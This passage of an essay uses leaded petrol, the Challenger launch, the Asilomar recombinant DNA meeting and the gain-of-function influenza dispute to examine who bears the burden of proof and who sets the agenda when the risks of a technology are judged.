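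Many of Kehoe's measurements were probably sound despite his industry funding, but that funding gave him great influence over which questions researchers asked. His laboratory looked for the blood lead level at which adults develop symptoms a doctor would notice, and arrived at 80 micrograms per decilitre. A study of whether much lower levels harmed children would have tested the critics' claim more directly, but the companies had little reason to pay for one. The Kehoe rule thus gave the companies, which benefited from uncertainty, a large say in how long it lasted.

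### The case for the industry

The makers had better arguments in 1925 than the outcome suggests. Geologists expected American oil to run short within decades, and Kettering believed that high-compression engines could get at least 50% more work from the same fuel. Those savings were real, but they depended on manufacturers redesigning their engines. A Navy officer told the conference that aviation petrol with tetraethyl lead was the Navy's only satisfactory aircraft fuel.

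The makers had a weaker case when they said there was no alternative. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that would reduce knock. Yet in 1922 he had written that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce it, as Kovarik shows from company papers and Midgley's publications. Howard himself told the conference that blends with benzol, which is mostly benzene, had made up 70% of Baltimore's motor fuel in 1923.

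Kovarik calls the denial deceit, and it was certainly false, but the alternatives still may not have been able to replace lead nationwide. Alcohol had to make up 10–20% of the fuel, which would have required a large new industry, and benzene is also poisonous. A proper comparison might still have favoured one of them, but the New York *World* reported that the conference had planned to hear from people with substitutes and decided at the last minute that the subject was outside its scope.

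It is also unfair to judge the committee by what scientists learned later. Doctors in the 1920s recognised lead poisoning by colic, paralysis and mental disturbance, and nobody had measured small losses of intelligence in apparently healthy children. Edsall had told the conference that the hazard looked considerable, but he then served on the committee and signed its report, which suggests that the Ohio results reassured him. Allowing sales to resume in 1926 was defensible on the evidence, but letting the follow-up lapse was much harder to defend, because the committee had said explicitly that its approval depended on what longer experience would show.

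### Normal lead and natural lead

For a study he reported in 1925, Kehoe needed a comparison group of men with no exposure to leaded petrol, so he went to Columbus, Ohio, where he understood that nobody had sold it. The laboratory still found lead in the excreta of all ten men whose samples it analysed. Edsall suspected a technical error, but the committee's chemists then found small amounts of lead in ten government laboratory workers in Washington, none of whom had any known exposure.

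Kehoe concluded that lead is a natural part of the human body. He argued that people had always taken it in with food and water, and that the body gets rid of it as fast as it comes in. He therefore held that lead was harmless below a certain threshold and that the public was far below it.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, found the flaw in this reasoning. He had been measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, clothing and even his hair kept contaminating the samples, so he had to develop much stricter methods to keep it out. In a 1965 article he estimated that the average American carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, while city air contained about 1 microgram, some 2,000 times as much.

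Even if all of Kehoe's measurements were right, his conclusion did not follow. The lead in the men from Columbus was normal in that nearly everyone had some, but it was not natural. Researchers also learn much less from comparing exposed people with controls if the controls are heavily exposed too. In Pollock's terms, Patterson had produced an undercutting defeater for the argument that leaded petrol was safe. The Kehoe rule demanded proof that ordinary levels of lead made anyone ill, which Patterson strongly suspected but had not shown.

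Kehoe reviewed the article before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. At Senate hearings in 1966, he testified that his research had shown leaded petrol was no danger to public health. Patterson told the senators that health agencies should not work with industry to decide whether the public was in danger. According to Kovarik, Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job because of his stand.

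The paediatrician Herbert Needleman supplied the kind of evidence Kehoe had asked for. A blood test mainly reflects recent exposure, so Needleman and colleagues (1979) collected milk teeth, which store lead for years, from schoolchildren near Boston. None of the children had a diagnosis of lead poisoning. The researchers compared 58 children who had high lead levels in their teeth with 100 who had low levels. The high-lead group had an average IQ of 102.1 and the low-lead group 106.6, and a difference remained after the researchers allowed for factors such as the mother's education. Teachers, who did not know the test results, also rated 2,146 children and described those with more lead as more distractible and disorganised.

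Families with more lead in their homes may differ in ways the researchers did not measure, and critics attacked the study's methods for years. Later studies that followed children from infancy found similar losses, some at much lower levels of lead.

### What ended leaded petrol

The American phase-out was well under way when Needleman published, so his results cannot have started it. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in exhaust by about 90%. They chose the catalytic converter, in which a coating of platinum or similar metals helps the gases react into less harmful ones. Lead coats the metal and ruins it, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. Most new American cars needed it from the 1975 model year. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no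 longer lost income when drivers bought unleaded petrol.

Converters alone would have removed lead gradually, as old cars wore out. In late 1973 the EPA also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol to protect public health, and Ethyl sued. The case tested both Kehoe's promise and the burden of proof. The law let the agency act against a fuel additive that "will endanger" health. A panel of judges first ruled for the companies, but in March 1976 the full appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four. The majority held that the agency could act on a significant risk of harm without first proving actual harm. The critics of 1925 had wanted such a rule, but Kovarik reports that neither side's lawyers knew anything about that earlier dispute.

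Health evidence mattered most in the 1980s. National surveys showed that Americans' average blood lead fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in lead used in petrol. The Reagan administration had considered relaxing the limits, but the EPA instead cut the permitted amount of lead by about 90% from the start of 1986, after its economists calculated that the benefits would be many times the costs. A complete US ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

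The health argument was therefore never the only pressure on the industry to remove lead. Carmakers already needed unleaded petrol for another reason, and refiners were already producing it, so by the time the evidence on children appeared, acting on it had become much cheaper.

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead exposure, an average of 2.6 each, with losses of nearly six points for people born in the late 1960s. The estimate uses children's blood lead levels from national surveys for the years since 1976 and, for earlier years, levels inferred from how much leaded petrol the country burned. It converts these levels to IQ losses using earlier studies of how much IQ falls as blood lead rises. The total is not a precise measure of the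 harm from petrol, because it includes lead from paint and water pipes and depends on the reliability of the earlier IQ studies.

### The eve of the Challenger launch

The burden of proof can also shift without anyone announcing it. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would make the rubber rings between the rockets' segments too stiff to seal the joints. Temperatures were forecast to fall well below freezing overnight. The coldest launch so far had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past the rings on that flight.

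NASA managers answered that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F (24°C), so the data did not establish that cold was the cause. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, conferred among themselves, and reversed the recommendation over the engineers' objections. A joint failed the next day, and all seven people on board died.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission on the accident that contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe. That night, he said, they had to prove beyond doubt that it was unsafe. The engineers had a few hours to do it, and their charts covered mainly the flights on which the rings had been damaged. When the commission added the undamaged flights, the link between cold and damage was much clearer. The rings were damaged on all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below, and on only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above.

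## Which questions are admitted: recombinant DNA

The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch were able to present their evidence, but other arguments are never heard because whoever sets the agenda leaves them out. The 1925 conference on leaded petrol reportedly decided at the last minute not to hear about substitutes for lead. In 1975, biologists who met to discuss recombinant DNA gave their full attention to one risk argument and set several others aside.

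Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms, and scientists usually put it into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign genes as it multiplies and sometimes uses them to make a product such as human insulin.

### The argument that changed decisions

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and called Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, to object. Berg saw no real danger at first, according to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), but Mertz no longer wanted to do the experiment. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed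 the experiment that autumn, and his laboratory never carried it out.

By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA. At a conference that June, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described combining two pieces of bacterial DNA, each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge.

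In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could carry it into other cells. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes both types in detail. Donald Fredrickson knew the dispute well because he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981.

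Scientists largely complied. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama pledged to stop experiments he had already begun, and David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set aside some of his polio research. These scientists changed their decisions although nobody had yet shown that the experiments could hurt anyone.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide what should follow the pause. They agreed that work could resume if each experiment took place under containment that matched its estimated risk. They also backed biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner of Britain's Medical Research Council had championed the idea. Four or five people voted against the final statement. The next day an NIH committee adopted it as interim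 rules for federally funded laboratories, and in June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines.

The warning had several advantages. It came from respected colleagues, who would count as partners in the terms of the experiments on auditors, and some of them were giving up their own experiments. They asked biologists to postpone certain projects rather than abandon the field, and biologists had plenty of other work to do in the meantime.

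### What the organisers left out

Biological weapons were the most serious omission. Baltimore, opening the meeting for the organisers, called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", then said the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that a working group on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes between bacteria, wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose. The organisers left this out. When someone asked why, Baltimore said it was "a conscious decision", because participants disagreed about whether the question was practical or a philosophical one about free inquiry.

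Berg offered a compromise, which most participants accepted, stating that some experiments should not be done with any containment then available. The new wording did not mention weapons, and it changed the objection from one about an experiment's purpose to one about the laboratory's containment.

South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) gives a different account of the organisers' motives. It says the organisers knew that many participants worried about weapons, but they feared an alarmist reaction and used the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as a pretext for avoiding the subject. For Baltimore, at least, the convention cannot have been much of a reason to avoid it, because Cobb found that he was still suggesting a treaty after the meeting, until an official from the US arms control agency told him that the convention already covered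 new weapons.

The Soviet Union had signed the convention, but before Asilomar it had begun a secret programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA. Some of the Soviet scientists at the meeting were part of that programme, according to Cobb's report on the 2025 anniversary, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The working group's worry was correct, and the organisers had set it aside without disputing it, though a debate among biologists would hardly have stopped a secret state programme.

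The genetic alteration of people had troubled scientists from the start. When Berg described his plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about 80 people argued until midnight about whether anyone should do such work. Berg wanted to discuss health hazards instead but could not get a word in. Mertz had also worried about where genetic engineering might lead, apart from the danger of infection. At Asilomar the organisers controlled the programme, and the genetic alteration of people was not on it. *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025), written by two critics of genetic engineering, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's summary that the meeting focused "on the means, not the ends".

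The organisers could defend this omission more easily. In 1975 nobody knew how to alter a person's genes safely, whereas laboratories could already do the deferred experiments. Still, opponents of human genetic engineering wanted it debated before it became possible, and that is difficult if the subject is postponed because it is remote.

Commercial control came up even less. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, which Boyer had developed with Stanford's Stanley Cohen. According to Cobb, Berg learned of it a few weeks before the meeting and was horrified. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. Stanford argued that a patent would help it enforce safety. Scientists from Merck, General Electric and other companies attended the meeting, but the rules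 that followed bound only federally funded laboratories. Companies could follow them voluntarily.

### Who should decide

On the third day, participants received an open letter from members of Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The signatories, who included molecular biologists from Harvard and MIT, did not believe their profession could regulate this research wisely on its own. They wanted the pause to continue until the public had a way to take part. Fredrickson reports that the meeting did not formally discuss the letter. Brenner later said that most people had read it and thrown it away.

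Nobody from the group was there to argue for it. The two main histories of the dispute agree that Berg had invited one of the signatories, who did not come, and another member thought that one left-wing critic among 150 people would be "a set-up". Berg had chosen the final guest list himself.

That evening Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks of their experiments against the benefits, because this was a decision for society. Another lawyer explained that they could be personally liable for accidents and that the secretary of labour might write their rules. The warnings did not persuade the scientists to share the decision, and Fredrickson writes that they became more determined to close ranks and show that they could finish what they had begun.

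The year before, Baltimore had told an audience at MIT that the meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to be too restrictive. He also acknowledged a tension between the scientists' interests and the public's. So the organisers had a stake in who should decide, and the form of the meeting largely settled that in their favour.

There were good practical reasons for a narrow agenda. The biologists knew something about containing bacteria but had no authority over armies or patent offices. They had three and a half days, and they argued until the last hour even about safety. One of the few non-scientists at the meeting later brought many of the leading participants back for its 25th anniversary. He reports in *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) that they agreed the original meeting had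 succeeded only because the organisers had deliberately limited it to safety. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, one of the meeting's main critics, conceded that a more open process might have lost control of the issues.

But this defence justifies a narrow meeting only if someone else takes up the questions the meeting leaves out. The organisers did not arrange for anyone to do so, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon took up one of them itself.

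### The Cambridge hearings

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The mayor of Cambridge, Al Vellucci, warned of incurable diseases and monsters, and the city council held a crowded hearing on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month halt to the experiments and a review by local residents.

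Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes the review. The board, which included a nun, an engineer and a community activist, visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research. It then recommended allowing the research under rules close to the NIH's, and Cambridge became the first American city to pass a law on recombinant DNA.

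The organisers of Asilomar had feared that outsiders would impose much harsher rules, but in this case the outsiders did not. One city is weak evidence, and the residents had the NIH guidelines to start from, but the result suggests that scientists could have shared the decision without losing the research. By 1978, members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the field. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission with a majority of non-scientists. Many biologists lobbied against such laws, Kennedy withdrew his support for his bill, and Congress passed none of the bills.

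### Testing the safety argument

For the argument about infection to hold, a laboratory bacterium had to escape, survive in people or elsewhere, make something harmful from its new DNA, and then either spread or pass that DNA to a hardier microbe. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s, so researchers could examine each step for that strain.

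Some of the relevant evidence was already available in 1975. Two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, told the Asilomar meeting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Anderson complained that hardly anyone there had experience with dangerous microbes. The participants may therefore have overestimated the risk of infection, while the agenda left out other risks.

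In June 1977 about 50 scientists, including specialists in infectious disease, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review existing research on the safety of K-12. When volunteers swallowed K-12, it did not settle in their intestines. Researchers had also tried to make it dangerous by inserting genes that help other bacteria cause disease, but had not produced a fully harmful strain. A microbe needs many abilities at once to cause an epidemic, and a fragment of foreign DNA was very unlikely to supply them all. The participants agreed unanimously that inserting such a fragment could not make K-12 cause an epidemic. Curtiss (1977), who had wanted tighter restrictions in 1974, now regarded experiments with K-12 as harmless and called for looser rules.

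The workshop did not rule out that K-12 could carry a tumour virus into the body, which had been Pollack's original fear. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH led a direct test. Their team put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into weakened K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice, some by mouth and some by injection. Mice catch polyoma very easily, so even a small release of active virus should have shown up.

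The team published its results in 1979. Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. The DNA was infectious when the researchers cut it out of the plasmid and injected it, so the bacteria had not destroyed it. Some mice also became infected when injected with bacterial viruses carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end.

Supporters of the research concluded that polyoma DNA was far less dangerous inside K-12 than in the virus itself. In *Nature*, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon took the infections as evidence that recombinant DNA could carry disease by a new route. The results are consistent with both readings. They are strong evidence against the fear that ordinary work with K-12 would spread tumour viruses, but they do not show that every such construction is harmless.

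The NIH greatly eased its rules for E. coli K-12 in January 1979, and a year later it put nearly all experiments in the lowest risk category. A member of its own advisory committee protested in December 1979 that this was premature. Supposedly disabled strains had survived in people at higher levels than researchers had predicted. No one had tested whether they could pass DNA to bacteria that live without oxygen, which make up most of the bacteria in the gut.

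### Susan Wright's objection

The historian Susan Wright argues that scientists had narrowed the question to one they could answer reassuringly. Her evidence includes the transcript of a meeting where they planned the risk tests. According to Grist, one participant said that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but would take them in the wrong direction politically. Another called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The group chose weakened bacteria, and Grist reports that even these gave some test animals tumours.

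The remarks are damaging, but the choice of K-12 also had a scientific justification. Most laboratories used that strain, so testing it was the best way to learn about the risk they were running. A bad motive does not make the polyoma results false, but it is a reason to check how far they extend. They apply only to K-12 and similar weakened strains. Research on microbes that already cause disease needed its own evidence and later became the subject of a separate dispute.

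The usual reply to Wright is that the accidents never happened. In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter saying that more than 250 studies had produced no sign of harm to people or the environment. That number alone was not very reassuring. Even if 1.2% of such studies caused a noticeable accident, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 250. The record since then is much stronger evidence of safety. Laboratories have used the technique for half a century and drug companies grow engineered microbes on an industrial scale, yet none of the epidemics that people feared in 1975 has occurred. The containment rules may be part of the reason, at least in the early years, so the record does not show that the pause was unnecessary.

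But this reply addresses only half of Wright's objection. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, she describes Asilomar as "an inherently political event". In her view, its purpose was to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls, so the organisers had to exclude the most fundamental questions about military, industrial and medical uses. The absence of a laboratory epidemic over fifty years does not address her objection that these questions were excluded.

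By 1980 neither the infection argument nor the weapons argument was delaying much research, but researchers had answered only the first. If the polyoma bacteria had infected most of the mice, the critics' case would have been stronger and the NIH would have found it hard to relax its rules. Nothing at Asilomar could have strengthened the weapons argument, because the organisers had excluded it from discussion at the start. The decision to resume work therefore shows that most participants thought they could control the risk of infection, but it is not evidence of what they thought about weapons.

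People can easily mistake an answer to one argument for an answer to all of them. In October 1977 one of the scientists who had signed the 1974 letter opposed a bill in the House of Representatives on the grounds that K-12 had turned out to be safe. This was a reasonable reply to people who wanted the law to prevent epidemics, but it didn't address the view that the public should have a say in the research even if it was safe.

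### The dispute over the lesson

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary. The organisers wanted to avoid the narrowness of the 1975 meeting, so they invited social scientists, activists, artists and many young researchers. The agenda included biological weapons, artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms into the environment.

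The participants published 27 separate statements, which they called "entreaties", rather than a single agreement like the one in 1975. Each statement needed the support of only about a tenth of those attending. Two of them, on reviving extinct animals and other uses of genetic engineering in conservation, only set out the arguments on each side. This supports the claim that the first meeting reached agreement because it was narrow, although the second was also larger and had no pause to end.

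The wide agenda also did not ensure that participants discussed everything important. Stevens and Newman had complained beforehand that human genetic engineering was missing again. Cobb, who attended, says participants did not debate it and said little about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, though the organisers had specifically raised those experiments.

Luis Campos, a historian and one of the organisers, told the gathering that some people remember the 1975 meeting as a model of responsible self-government, some as a needless disruption of research, and others as a self-serving attempt by an elite to escape regulation (Cernea Clark, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, 2025). The first and third descriptions can both be true, because the scientists accepted real limits on their work partly to keep control of it.

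Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the model has failed by its own standards, because self-regulation can protect scientists' autonomy for a while but has ultimately "engendered reactive distrust". The uproar of 1976 and 1977 fits this account, since the public learned of the decision only after scientists had made it. But the uproar had largely died down by 1980, and later distrust of biotechnology has had many other causes, so it is hard to say how much of it began at Asilomar. In Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), the microbiologist Michael Imperiale thinks it was right for experts to handle the matter in 1975, when very few people could do the work, but no longer believes that researchers alone should decide.

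Cobb argues that no technology is inevitable, and that people should debate whether to develop one before it becomes a commercial reality, because large financial interests soon make it very difficult to restrict. Recombinant DNA only partly fits this argument. Stanford had already applied for its patent when the scientists met, and they still accepted the rules. But Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and several teams were soon racing to clone the insulin gene. Yi reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the containment rules during that race.

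## Review procedures in place of an answer: gain-of-function research

In 2011 a dispute began over research on microbes that already cause serious disease. The earlier tests of recombinant DNA used weakened bacteria and had not covered such microbes. Gain-of-function research, broadly defined, gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most of it endangers nobody. The dispute is about the small part that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Critics argue that an accident in this work could start a pandemic and that the knowledge gained is not worth the risk.

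The US government funds much of this research, so it is one of the developers in this case. For more than a decade it responded to critics with expert reports, a temporary halt and several sets of review rules, without deciding whether the critics were right. Then, in July 2026, it barred federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research.

### Two influenza papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. In late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on altered versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, what the journals should do. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies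 for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that the board first advised the journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012, after considering revised versions, the board voted unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other.

Both votes were about publication. The laboratories had already made the viruses, and officials had not asked the board whether anyone should make more. No American policy covered that question either. In June 2007 the board had approved a proposal for overseeing research that could be misused, but *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* points out that no policy followed until the influenza papers prompted one almost five years later.

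In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, a pause they later extended to a year. Like the biologists before Asilomar, they halted their own work while others argued about it. When leading researchers called for the pause to end, they cited draft government rules for reviewing this kind of research, among other reasons. The final rules, published in February 2013, required reviewers to find that the safety risks could be "sufficiently mitigated", but did not define an acceptable level of risk. The prospect of a review helped the work to resume before anyone had settled the critics' argument.

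### The 2014 funding pause

In 2014 the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported a series of accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. The accidents showed that even excellent laboratories make serious mistakes, though none of them involved gain-of-function research.

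Critics calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group urged scientists to curtail work on new potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively assessed the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that such research was safe and essential. The group added that nobody could accurately weigh the risks and benefits in advance because the results were often unexpected.

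On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. Epstein describes this change of decision as a response to the accidents. As with leaded petrol, critics had been making their case for years before an accident prompted anyone to act, although here the accidents also supported one of their premises.

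### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who ran a centre for health security, tried to put a number on the danger. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and estimated how many deaths to expect when one laboratory works for one year on a virulent, transmissible influenza virus:

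expected deaths = P(a worker is infected) × P(the infection spreads widely) × deaths in the pandemic

They estimated the infection rate from accident reports made to the US government from 2004 to 2010. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Records from one NIH institute suggested a higher rate, with three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.

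For the chance of spread, they drew on a simulation study, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, which suggested that an infection would escape control 10–20% of the time. Simpler models gave 5% to 60%. Multiplying 0.2% by that wider range gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year.

Past influenza pandemics infected 24–38% of the world's population. If a new one infected the same share of 7 billion people and killed between 1% and 60% of them, between 17 million and 1.6 billion people would die. Lipsitch and Inglesby's paper, as first published, gives a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion, but its later calculations fit a lower bound of about 20 million, so the 2 million looks like a mistake. The paper puts the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

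The upper figure combines the worst value of every input, so it is not a forecast. They also listed reasons why the whole range might be too high, including that most laboratories doing this work take extra precautions and that a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. Other factors, such as weaker safety standards in some countries, suggest the range might be too low.

Small annual risks also add up. In 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, that many laboratories would together have a 1.4% to 13% chance of starting a pandemic within ten years.

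### Fouchier's reply

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same accident reports and concluded that the risk was negligible. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the rate below one infection per 70,000 workers per year. He then divided that rate by ten to account for his laboratory's extra precautions, and lowered it further for vaccination (65% effective) and prompt antiviral treatment (80% effective). With ten people in the laboratory, he expected less than one infection in a million years.

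He lowered his estimate of the chance of spread even more. Starting from the critics' 5–60%, he divided by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine anyone exposed, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets. By these figures, an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

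| For one laboratory in one year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker is infected | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million | 2,000 |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Chance of both | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | about 40 million |

They therefore differ most about what happens after a worker is infected. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) objected that Fouchier had no data for the factor of 100 he assigned to quarantine. Clinical studies suggested that vaccines and antivirals together make a patient only five to eight times less infectious. More importantly, treatment and quarantine help only if somebody notices the infection. In three accidents at the CDC, staff sent material they believed was harmless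 out of the secure laboratory, and no precaution in that laboratory could protect the people who received it.

Fouchier multiplied the effects of his safeguards as if they were independent, but one unnoticed infection gets past several at once. Suppose that 5% of infections go unnoticed, the low end of the range Lipsitch and Inglesby cite, and that 5% of those spread widely. Then at least 0.25% of all infections spread widely, however well quarantine works for the rest, which is 1,000 times Fouchier's lowest figure.

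Fouchier's infection rate had problems too. After zero infections in n laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, and he had counted years of work in laboratories that handled only bacteria. Viruses had infected laboratory workers in other countries, including during the SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research* (Rozell, 2015) cites investigative reporting that American laboratories generally under-report accidents.

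Fouchier's point about ferrets is more plausible, but it weakens his own case for the research. He had originally called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The experiments were meant to identify natural strains that might start a human pandemic, so if a virus adapted to ferrets is much less dangerous to people, the experiments are safer but health officials also learn less from them.

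Lipsitch and Inglesby added that anyone who calculates a tiny probability of disaster should also consider the chance that the calculation is wrong. If there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's calculation is wrong and their own lowest estimate is right, the risk per laboratory-year is at least one in a million, about 30,000 times the highest figure in his reply.

Klotz (2015), in *Combined Public Comments May 2015*, had calculated the potential deaths using Fouchier's own low infection rate, and complained that Fouchier "does not once address" the result. Fouchier responded that inspectors had approved his laboratory and that many of the safety arguments applied equally to natural pathogens. Those arguments do apply to both, but a worker infected with natural H5N1 would probably infect nobody else. Fouchier gave good reasons to think a laboratory like his is safer than average, perhaps much safer,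 but he did not show that the risk is negligible.

### What the official review decided

Lipsitch and Inglesby submitted their paper to the advisory board as a public comment in November 2014. The NIH hired a private firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits, and Gryphon delivered its report in April 2016. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* summarises the report as putting the yearly chance that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. This is lower than the critics' estimate, since it covers the whole country, but much closer to it than to Fouchier's. Even a hundred laboratories would together have a risk thousands of times smaller than Gryphon's lowest estimate if Fouchier's figures were right.

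Better numbers would have required better data. Ritterson and Casagrande, who worked on Gryphon's assessment, later called for basic research into laboratory safety (*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, 2017).

But to decide whether the research should continue, somebody has to judge how much risk the benefits are worth, not just how likely a pandemic is. In May 2016 the advisory board recommended an extra review for the riskiest proposals, in which officials would judge whether the potential benefits justified the risks. The board set no maximum acceptable chance of a pandemic, and Epstein points out that it did not require the benefits to be specific or likely either. In December 2017 the health department, which includes the NIH, adopted a review framework along these lines and lifted the pause on its own funding.

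Critics had asked for a halt and a quantitative assessment, and officials gave them both. Reviewing experiments one at a time also makes sense, because their risks and benefits vary. But a case-by-case review assumes that some of these experiments are worth the risk, which was part of what the critics disputed. Lipsitch and Inglesby had argued that each project should have to be better than any safer research the same money could fund. Under the framework, reviewers compared a project only with safer ways to answer "the same question", so it could pass that test even if another question was far more worth studying.

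### Four projects in seven years

By 2024 the health department had reviewed four projects under the framework. Two were left over from the pause, and it approved both after changes meant to lower the risks and raise the benefits. It funded only the less dangerous parts of a project submitted in 2019, and rejected one submitted in 2024. The reviewers therefore changed decisions about projects that reached them.

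The low number surprised people who had helped write the policy, according to Epstein. In a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create the kind of enhanced pathogens the framework covered. Some may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. Alternatively, most of the relevant research may never have reached the reviewers. The agency funding a project decided whether to refer it, so the NIH screened its own grants, much as AI companies now write risk reports on their own models.

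A grant that supported work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology shows how much depended on this screening. The NIH judged that the grant fell outside both the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework, though it required the researchers to stop and report if altered viruses grew much faster than the original. Critics dispute this judgement. The NIH says the project's viruses were too different from the one behind Covid-19 to have produced it. Epstein finds no definitive evidence for either a natural or a laboratory origin, and thinks the rules were subjective enough to allow the NIH's decision. Under clearer rules, or with an outside body applying them, the grant might have received a full review, whether or not it had any connection to the pandemic.

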